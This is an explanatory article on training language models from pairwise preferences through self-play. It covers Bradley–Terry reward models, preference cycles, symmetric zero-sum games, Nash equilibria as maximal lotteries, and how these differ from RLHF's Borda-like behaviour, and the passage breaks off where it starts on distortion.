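# Self-play training from pairwise preferences and the symmetric zero-sum game behind it

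## Pairwise comparisons, reward scores and preference cycles

Self-play training from pairwise preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly language models. A judge, either a person or a model that stands in for people, compares two outputs of the same system. Training makes the preferred output more likely, and the process repeats with the updated system. Researchers developed these methods as an alternative to the usual way of learning from human preferences, which treats each comparison as evidence about a hidden score and trains the system to score highly. The two approaches differ when people's preferences do not form a single ranking. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of scores can represent such a cycle, but the theory of two-player games still provides a solution.

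A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. It writes the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, at each step assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The policy is the rule that assigns such a distribution to every prompt, and π(y) is the probability that policy π gives to response y. The notation omits the prompt because it usually stays fixed through an argument. Training raises the probabilities of some responses and, since the probabilities must sum to one, lowers those of others.

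### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Training needs some signal of which responses are better. For arithmetic or code, a program can often check the answer. No formula can determine whether a condolence letter has the right tone, and scores out of ten are a poor substitute because one rater may give a seven to a letter that another gives a five. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that reinforcement learning from human feedback has spread across robotics, recommendation and search partly because people find it relatively easy to compare two behaviours. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

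In practice, a rater compares two responses to the same prompt on a scale, for instance five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a record of which response won. Lambert notes that even when both responses are wrong, the comparison still carries information about which is less wrong.

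P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′. If the judge is a person picked at random from a population, this is the share of the population that prefers y. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, so if 70% prefer y to y′, then 30% prefer y′ to y.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method for using such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows pretraining on web text, along with imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

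The recipe starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample responses from it, or from close relatives of it, and raters compare them in pairs. Then comes the reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r(y), for a prompt and response together. To connect rewards with comparisons, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

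P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Lowering the average loss over many thousands of comparisons pushes the scores towards agreement with the raters.

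The Bradley–Terry formula makes a substantive assumption about people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a model in which a chooser perceives each option's true score plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows exactly when the noise has a Gumbel distribution. Under this model, a 60–40 split between two responses comes from noise around one common set of scores. The same split could also come from two groups of people with settled and opposite tastes, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

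The Bradley–Terry model also links the probabilities of different pairs. If people prefer a to b by odds of two to one, and b to c by two to one, the model implies that they prefer a to c by four to one, or 80% of the time. The odds in real preference data need not multiply this way.

With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning takes over. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards those that scored well. Left unchecked this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and hard enough optimisation ends in responses that score highly and read badly. RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from which this stage began. The objective is to maximise

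average of r(y) under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], summing over all responses y.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives each 50%, and the trained policy gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. If the trained policy had stayed at 50–50, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, the divergence is infinite, so the penalty rules out such responses.

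Suppose now that "yes" scores one point more than "no". Moving from 50–50 to 90–10 raises the average reward by 0.4 and costs 0.37τ. The best trade-off over all policies has a closed form, which both Lambert and Zeng and colleagues derive:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

In the example, the probability of "yes" is 73% at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and above 99.9% at τ = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, even a modest lead in score makes "yes" nearly certain.

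Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular variant that needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on stored comparisons, using the closed form above to compute a reward from the policy's own probabilities. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Three consistent people, one inconsistent majority

If a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, then a scores higher than c. A sensible person's preferences may well be ordered this way, but a majority's preferences can lack such an order even when every member of the group is sensible.

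Let three people each rank three responses to a medical question: a is brief, b is thorough and c is reassuring.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | b | c |
| Ben | b | c | a |
| Chloe | c | a | b |

Ana and Chloe prefer a to b, Ana and Ben prefer b to c, and Ben and Chloe prefer c to a. These two-to-one majorities form a loop, or preference cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three rankings, each held by a third of a population, so that P(a ≻ b) = P(b ≻ c) = P(c ≻ a) = 2/3.

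No scores can represent this, and the proof is short:

If the response with majority support had the higher score in every pair, then r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible because r(a) cannot exceed itself.

The proof does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger reward model or dataset would not help, because no assignment of a single score to each response can represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse: if there are no exact ties and no cycles, some set of scores puts every pair in the right order, though it may still get the percentages wrong, as with the multiplying odds above. How often cycles occur in real comparison data is a separate empirical question.

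For this cycle, given equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit assigns a, b and c the same score. It predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although every vote went two to one. The fit is also sensitive to small changes in the votes. If 34% of a large population share Ana's ranking, 33% Ben's and 33% Chloe's, then a has the highest score by a small margin. As τ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy moves towards answering a every time, even though 66% of that population prefers c to a.

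Policies can form cycles even when people don't disagree and the judge ranks responses consistently. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of a classic puzzle about dice. Suppose the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the larger. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This cycle is fairly harmless, since a policy that always answers 9 beats all three. No single response does the same for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because for every response there is an alternative that two of them prefer.

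### Rock-paper-scissors and Nash equilibrium

Game theory has long dealt with contests of this shape. A two-player game consists of two players, a set of options for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The players choose without seeing each other's choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
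| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player receives the same amounts with the signs reversed.

A player who always picks the same option follows a pure strategy. Every pure strategy here can be beaten. If a player always shows rock, the opponent can play paper and win every round. A mixed strategy instead picks each option with a set probability. A poorly chosen mixture can still be exploited. If a player shows rock with probability one half and paper and scissors with probability one quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. If the player picks each option with probability one third, the average payoff is zero whatever the opponent does.

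When both players use the one-third mixture, neither can do better by switching alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but it doesn't exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who always shows rock, the mixture still averages zero, while always playing paper would win every round.

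The three responses a, b and c follow the same pattern, with two-to-one majorities in place of certain wins. A language model's policy is already a mixed strategy, because it assigns a probability to every response and samples from them. Suppose one policy gives a, b and c with probability one third each, and its opponent always answers a. The judge prefers the mixed policy's response with probability 1/2 when it is also a (a tie, settled by a coin toss), 1/3 when it is b and 2/3 when it is c. The average is one half. The same calculation gives one half against b and against c, and therefore against any mixture of the three. Swamy and colleagues recommend randomising in this way in their own example of a cycle. No large group is then consistently unhappy, although not everyone gets their favourite each time.

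Training can instead aim for a policy that no other policy beats. Swamy et al. and Munos et al. both take this approach, dropping the reward score and using the comparisons directly. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that the judge prefers a response sampled from policy π to one sampled from policy π′. An unbeaten policy π has P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π′.

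## The preference matrix as a symmetric zero-sum game

An unbeaten policy is an equilibrium strategy in a simple game. For a given prompt, two players each submit a response without seeing the other's, and the judge picks one of the two. The player who submits y against y′ receives

A(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − ½.

If 70% of people prefer y, the player who submitted it gets 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the other player gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If people are split 50–50, both get 0. The preference matrix is the table of these payoffs for every pair of responses. For the three medical answers that Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked, it has the same pattern as rock-paper-scissors, except that each win is worth 1/6 instead of 1.

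### Zero-sum, constant-sum and antisymmetric

Each player's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred, minus ½. Because P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, the two payoffs sum to zero, which is all that "zero-sum" means here. The players are policies, often two copies of one language model, and the people who judge their responses need not be in conflict. If everyone prefers y to y′, the payoffs are +½ and −½.

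Munos and colleagues give the players payoffs of P and 1 − P, without subtracting ½. These payoffs always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from every payoff lowers the result of every strategy equally, so it doesn't change which strategy is best. Swamy and colleagues use 2P − 1, which is twice A, and doubling the payoffs doesn't change the best strategy either.

A symmetric game must also give both players the same options and the same payoffs for using them. Some zero-sum games fail this. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so the two have different jobs. In the preference game, both players choose from the same set of responses, and the payoff depends only on what they submit. Being symmetric and zero-sum together amounts to antisymmetry:

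A(y, y′) = −A(y′, y).

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the payoff, so a response played against itself must have a payoff of zero, the only number equal to its own negative. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition as P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, where Pᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged and 11ᵀ is a table of ones. They say this identity is why it is enough to train one policy instead of two. The identity assumes that the order in which the responses appear doesn't affect the judge's choice, which isn't true of some real judges.

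Payoffs extend from responses to policies by averaging:

A(π, π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · A(y, y′), summing over all pairs of responses.

The payoff A(π, π′) equals P(π ≻ π′) − ½. Swapping the two policies flips the sign of every term, so A(π, π′) = −A(π′, π). In particular, A(π, π) = 0, because any policy wins half of its comparisons against itself.

Averaging also makes it easier to check whether a policy π is unbeaten. A rival policy's payoff against π is a weighted average of the payoffs of its responses, so it can't exceed the payoff of the best one. It is therefore enough to check that no single response beats π, which takes three checks when there are three responses.

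With many prompts, the payoff is also averaged over prompts. Suppose a policy loses to some response on one prompt. A rival could give that response on that prompt, copy the policy on all the others, and beat it on average. So a policy that no rival beats on average must be unbeaten on every prompt that can come up, and each prompt can be analyzed separately.

### Consequences of antisymmetry

In any Nash equilibrium of this game, both players have an average payoff of zero. If the players use π and π′ and the first player's average payoff is below zero, that player could raise it to zero by switching to π′, because A(π′, π′) = 0. Neither player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so the first player's average payoff must be at least zero. The same argument applies to the second player, and since the payoffs sum to zero, both must be zero. This equilibrium payoff is called the value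 of the game, and a value of zero means that neither player can guarantee itself a preference rate above one half.

The two players also have the same optimal strategies. If π belongs to an equilibrium, no response earns more than zero against it, so A(y, π) ≤ 0 for every y. By antisymmetry, A(π, y) ≥ 0 for every y, which is the definition of an unbeaten policy. This condition is the same for both players, so a policy that is unbeaten for one is unbeaten for the other. Both can therefore play the same π, in which case each averages zero and neither can gain by switching. The encyclopedia entry *Symmetric zero-sum two-person game* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists the zero value and the shared optimal strategies as the basic properties of such games.

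All this assumes that some equilibrium exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees one for every zero-sum game with finitely many options. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, gives a proof for the symmetric case that leads straight to a shared policy:

1. For any policy s, let f(s) be the policy x with the highest value of A(x, s) minus a small multiple of the squared distance between x and s. The distance term ensures that there is only one such policy and that f(s) moves continuously as s does.
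2. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from the set of policies to itself leaves at least one policy where it is. So f(s) = s for some s.
3. Suppose some policy u beat this s. Moving s a small step towards u would raise the payoff in proportion to the step, while the distance penalty would grow only with the step's square. A short enough step would therefore pay, and f(s) would differ from s. So nothing beats s.

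A game may have several equilibria, and antisymmetry makes their strategies interchangeable. If π and π′ are both unbeaten, then A(π, π′) ≥ 0 because π doesn't lose to π′, and A(π′, π) ≥ 0 because π′ doesn't lose to π. These two numbers are negatives of each other, so both are zero, and the policies tie. If two training runs reach different equilibria for the same judge, the judge will therefore prefer each policy to the other equally often, even if their responses look nothing alike.

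Each response that an equilibrium policy uses also ties with the policy itself. The reason is that a policy's payoff against itself is an average over its own responses:

0 = A(π, π) = Σ π(y) · A(y, π).

No response beats π, so no term in the sum is positive, and the terms can sum to zero only if each of them is zero. So A(y, π) = 0 whenever π(y) > 0. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, uses the same averaging argument for zero-sum games in general. Among the responses that the policy gives at equilibrium, a more probable one does no better against the policy. A response given 57% of the time has the same win rate against it as one given 14% of the time.

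### A worked example

Let three responses have these preference probabilities:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 0.6, P(2 ≻ 3) = 0.7, P(3 ≻ 1) = 0.9.

They form a cycle with unequal majorities. The preference matrix, with the row player's payoffs, is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| **2** | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| **3** | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

An equilibrium must use all three responses. A policy that always gives the same response loses to the response that beats it. A policy that mixes only two fails the tie condition, because one of them beats the other, so the losing one does worse than a tie against the mixture.

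Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three responses. Response 1 ties with the policy if its gains against 2 cancel its losses against 3, which means 0.1 · p₂ = 0.4 · p₃, so p₂ is four times p₃. Response 2 ties if 0.2 · p₃ = 0.1 · p₁, so p₁ is twice p₃. Since the probabilities sum to one, the only solution is (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), or about 29%, 57% and 14%.

The same steps show that in any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margin is 0.2 between responses 2 and 3, 0.4 between 3 and 1, and 0.1 between 1 and 2, so the probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1.

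The win rates against this policy confirm the three ties:

- Response 1: (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5
- Response 2: (2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.7) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5
- Response 3: (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

A response's own margins don't enter its probability. In this example, the large margin is response 3's win over response 1. Any policy that uses response 1 can lose heavily to response 3, and only response 2 beats response 3, so the policy needs a lot of response 2 to offset that loss.

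Reward scores lead to a very different choice. The next table lists each response's average win rate against the other two, its Bradley–Terry score (with response 1 set to zero), and its equilibrium probability.

| Response | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (60% + 10%) / 2 = 35% | 0 | 29% |
| 2 | (40% + 70%) / 2 = 55% | 0.55 | 57% |
| 3 | (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% | 0.69 | 14% |

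Response 3 has the best average win rate and the highest score, yet the equilibrium policy uses it least. When every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the scores follow the same order as the average win rates. The fitted model predicts that 3 beats 2 with probability 53% (the true figure is 30%) and that 2 beats 1 with probability 63% (the true figure is 40%), so it gets two of the three majorities backwards. Optimising these scores hard produces a policy that always gives response 3, even though 70% of people prefer response 2 to it.

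Swamy and colleagues make the same point with a cycle in which 70% prefer a to b, everyone prefers b to c, and everyone prefers c to a. The margins above 1/2 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule gives a and b probability 5/12 each and c probability 1/6, which matches their answer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same preferences ranks b first.

The rule also shows that a small change in the votes barely moves the equilibrium in this example. When the population splits 34–33–33 between the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the small lead that tipped the reward scores towards a gives margins of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16, so a and c get 34% each and b gets 32%. Munos and colleagues find the same gradual response in their own three-group example.

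For larger tables, linear programming can find an equilibrium, since the conditions A(π, y) ≥ 0 are linear in the probabilities. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the table is too large to write down, and training has to use sampled comparisons.

### Several equilibria, and no guaranteed margin

Symmetry does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium. The simplest exception is a pair of responses that the judge can't tell apart, such as two copies of a text that differ by a trailing space. Any division of probability between them works equally well. Zhou gives a less obvious example with four options. Scaled down to fit preference probabilities, and with the options renamed d, e, f and g, it looks like this (each entry is the probability that the judge prefers the row's response):

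| | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **e** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **f** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **g** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mixture of d and e is unbeaten if d has between one third and two thirds of the probability. If d has more, f beats the mixture, and if d has less, g beats it.

Zhou shows that the slightest lead for d over e removes this freedom. If 51% prefer d to e, the only equilibrium gives d 64.5%, e 32.3% and f 3.2%. If 49% prefer d, the same calculation gives d 32.3%, e 64.5% and g 3.2%. A shift of two percentage points in one comparison halves the probability of d, so the gradual response in the three-way cycle doesn't occur in every game. Although the policy can jump, its quality, measured by its worst preference rate, changes only slightly. After the shift, the old policy still wins at least 48.7% of comparisons against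 any opponent.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explains why there is either one equilibrium or infinitely many. If two policies are unbeaten, so is every mixture of them, because a weighted average of payoffs that are at least zero is at least zero. Games with several equilibria are exceptional and have probability zero when the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Brandl also cites a 1997 result by Laffond and colleagues that the equilibrium is unique if the payoff between every two different options is an odd whole number. When an odd number of judges all vote on every pair, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do, the winner's lead in votes is always odd, so there is exactly one equilibrium. For larger or noisier problems, a KL penalty to a reference policy can enforce uniqueness.

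A unique equilibrium always uses an odd number of responses. Brandl's proof supposes that it uses an even number and sets one of them aside, which leaves an odd-sized antisymmetric table. Swapping the table's rows and columns leaves its determinant unchanged. But the swap also flips the sign of every entry, which flips the sign of the determinant because the table's size is odd, so the determinant must be zero. We can therefore shift weight among the remaining responses without changing any of their payoffs. Responses outside the mixture lose strictly to it when the equilibrium is unique, so a small enough shift doesn't make them profitable. Such a shift, in whichever direction doesn't help the response set aside, gives a second equilibrium after rescaling, which contradicts uniqueness. The result can fail in games that aren't symmetric, such as matching pennies, which has a unique equilibrium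 that uses two options.

So even when four responses form a cycle, the equilibrium policy may not use all four. Liu and colleagues give an example in which every majority is two to one. Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. In the other two pairs, 3 beats 1 and 2 beats 4. The only equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of responses 1, 2 and 3 and zero to 4, which wins 44% of comparisons against that mixture.

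Symmetry also does not guarantee that the equilibrium policy wins by a margin. As in rock-paper-scissors, the policy only ties with any opponent that sticks to responses in the equilibrium mixture, however weak that opponent is. It can do better than tie only against opponents that sometimes use other responses. A high win rate against one particular opponent is therefore a different goal, and another policy may achieve it better.

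### When a single response is enough

The equilibrium policy doesn't have to randomise. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers in a one-on-one comparison with every other response. Liu and colleagues prove that when no two responses are exactly tied, a deterministic equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In that case, always giving the Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium.

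The proof relies mainly on the definition of an unbeaten policy. If always giving y* is an equilibrium strategy, then no response beats y*. Since there are no ties between different responses, y* beats every other response, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats every other response and ties with itself, so no policy beats always giving it. The equilibrium strategy is also unique. Any other policy sometimes gives a response that y* beats, and at best ties with y* the rest of the time, so it loses to y* on average and cannot be an equilibrium strategy.

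If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses. Two aren't enough because one would beat the other, as in the worked example.

An earlier version of the theorem allows for ties. In *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) show that a symmetric zero-sum game has a deterministic equilibrium exactly when at least one option loses to no other. They call a game without such an option a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. A response can therefore be an equilibrium strategy even if it only ties with some of its rivals, but the equilibrium may no longer be unique. For example, if there are only two responses and people split evenly between them, always giving either one is an equilibrium strategy, and so is any mixture of the two.

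The condition concerns the top of the ordering and allows cycles elsewhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four responses:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **2** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **3** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **4** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but response 4 narrowly beats all three, so the equilibrium policy always gives response 4. Duersch and colleagues give a starker example, in which rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that beats the other three. The original cycle remains in the table, but a sensible player always plays the fourth move. A cycle in comparison data therefore doesn't show that the equilibrium policy will randomise. The policy has to randomise only when every response loses to at least one other.

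Duersch and colleagues also identify a condition that guarantees a deterministic equilibrium, meaning that some response is unbeaten. The condition holds if the responses can be ordered, say from shortest to longest, so that the payoff against any fixed opponent never rises again once it has started to fall. The peak may be in a different place for each opponent. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model meet this condition when the responses are ordered from lowest score to highest, because the payoff against any opponent rises with the score. The response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, and as the KL penalty goes to zero, RLHF and the game lead to the same policy.

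When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the equilibrium policy and the Bradley–Terry fit can disagree even without a cycle. Liu and colleagues describe five raters and three responses. Two raters rank the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. Response 1 loses to response 3 but beats response 2 by five votes to none. Its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for response 3, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts response 1 first. The majority preferences form a consistent ranking, 3 over 1 over 2, which some set of scores could represent. The fitted scores give a different order because they also depend on the size of each majority, whereas a Condorcet winner only has to win every comparison. Response 3 is not necessarily the fairer choice,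 since two of the five raters put it last and nobody puts response 1 last.

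## What the equilibrium chooses when people disagree

Choosing a response for those five raters is like holding a small election in which the raters are voters, the responses are candidates, and each training method is a voting rule. Voting theorists call the equilibrium policy the maximal lottery, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to the candidates. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered it since.

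Kreweras counted only who won each pairwise vote, so a majority of 51% weighed as much as one of 90%. Fishburn's definition also covers versions that use the size of the majority, as the preference matrix A does.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) connected this literature to language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Munos and colleagues call training towards the equilibrium Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution without a KL penalty is the maximal lottery. The proof allows for people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they then choose at random. If they tended to pick whichever response came first, the proof would no longer apply, so developers have to shuffle the order.

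### The properties that single out the maximal lottery

A maximal lottery always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, a property called Condorcet consistency. If there isn't, it gives only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle and a fourth response d loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The Smith set is then a, b and c, and the equilibrium policy never gives d, however narrow the defeats. If a policy sometimes gave d, a rival could beat it by copying it but dropping d and scaling up the other probabilities. The rival would tie on average against the responses it kept and win against d.

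If the same policy is an equilibrium for two groups of people separately, it is also an equilibrium for both together, because the merged group's preference matrix is a weighted average of the two. Swamy and colleagues note that this matters for developers who reuse preference datasets. No Condorcet-consistent rule without randomness has this property. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, with three candidates, nine voters are enough to produce a conflict. Merging can also add equilibria. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, every pairwise vote ties, so every policy is an equilibrium.

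A clone is a near-copy of a candidate that every voter ranks next to the original. Suppose the population is again split equally between the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and we add a paraphrase c′ of the reassuring answer c, with people evenly divided between c and c′. The equilibrium still gives a and b one third each, and the two versions of c share the remaining third. Maximising the reward from a reward model, by contrast, would now produce b every time. All three responses had the same average win rate before the paraphrase was added, but b now has 56%, c and c′ have 50% and a has 44%, because b's wins over the reassuring answer now count twice.

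Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this is a serious problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The learned reward can then depend on how many variants of each answer happened to be in the sample.

Brandl and colleagues use a stronger version of the clone property, composition consistency, which also requires clones to divide their share in the same proportions as if they were the only candidates. So if two thirds of people preferred c to c′, c would take the whole third. Their main theorem is that, under mild background conditions, the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and the merging property. No rule without randomness satisfies both. Brandl and Brandt extend the result from idealised populations to finite numbers of voters.

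How much the theorem proves depends on whether one accepts its axioms, especially composition consistency. Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and selects that voter's favourite. It has the merging property and the basic clone property, and it gives every minority its proportional share, but it fails composition consistency and Condorcet consistency. Someone who wants proportional outcomes therefore has a principled reason to reject the axioms that lead to the maximal lottery.

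### Reward maximisation as a different voting rule

RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model also corresponds to an old voting rule, the Borda count, because its scores rank responses by their average win rate, as in the worked example. Halpern and colleagues prove this in general, weighting each opponent by how often developers sample it for comparison. They describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability. It tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly dislikes over a response that a narrow majority prefers. Critics complain that the compromise is often bland.

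Swamy and colleagues instead compare reward-based methods to the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise majorities a response wins. That description fits when developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the scores, as many do. When they fit the scores to the full vote percentages, the rule is Borda.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population with the same voting pattern as the five raters in the previous section, in which two fifths rank red, green, blue and three fifths rank blue, red, green. After standard RLHF, the model chose red almost every time, although most of the population ranked blue first. After training with Swamy and colleagues' self-play algorithm, it chose blue almost every time.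 Without green on the list, both methods led to blue, so including a colour that nobody ranked first had changed the RLHF result. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, self-play led to each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms that both methods reach their theoretical targets in a very simple setting without real users.

The equilibrium doesn't change when an option it never uses is removed, which is part of what *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) and Brandl and colleagues call agenda consistency. Removing an option it does use can change the equilibrium a lot. For example, if c is removed from the cycle, a beats b by two to one, so the probability of a rises from one third to one.

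Munos and colleagues give an example of how the two approaches respond to a small change in the population. There are three types of people and three responses, and each type cares about only one pair:

- Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁.
- Type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃.
- Type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂.

On the other pairs, everyone chooses at random. If the types are equally common, each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, made up of the third who care and half of the rest. The equilibrium is one third each. Now let type 1 have a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε. For ε = 0.01 and ε = −0.01, the results are:

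| Share of type 1 | Equilibrium (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | y₁ |
| 34.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | y₂ |

A shift of two percentage points in one group moves the equilibrium probabilities by at most two points, but it switches a policy that maximises reward from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂.

The flip is this sharp only when the KL penalty is very weak. At ε = 0.01, the scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by about 0.02. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses, RLHF would give y₁ 37% and y₂ 30%. The equilibrium isn't always stable either, as Zhou's four-option game showed.

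Swamy and colleagues prove that, for some preferences and some reference policy, neither RLHF nor DPO has the equilibrium policy as its optimum. Their proof sketch uses a uniform reference policy and three responses with equilibrium probabilities x, x and 1 − 2x, where x lies between one third and one half. A reward model can rank one response first, tie two for first place or tie all three. Maximising the reward then gives (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) or (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), up to reordering, none of which matches the equilibrium.

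A KL penalty doesn't fix the reward model's mismatch with the equilibrium. In the cycle from the previous section, a and b are equally likely at equilibrium, but the Bradley–Terry fit scores b above a. With a uniform reference policy, RLHF then gives b more probability than a at every value of τ. However, the theorem assumes one fixed reward model. Swamy and colleagues say that RLHF or DPO might reach the equilibrium on average if developers kept collecting comparisons from the current policy and updated the reward often enough.

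### Distortion: how much average welfare a method can lose

Respecting majorities is one aim, and making people satisfied on average is another. Pairwise comparisons don't directly show how satisfied anyone is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction a method can lose as a result. They assume that user i gets a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 from each response and makes noisy comparisons:

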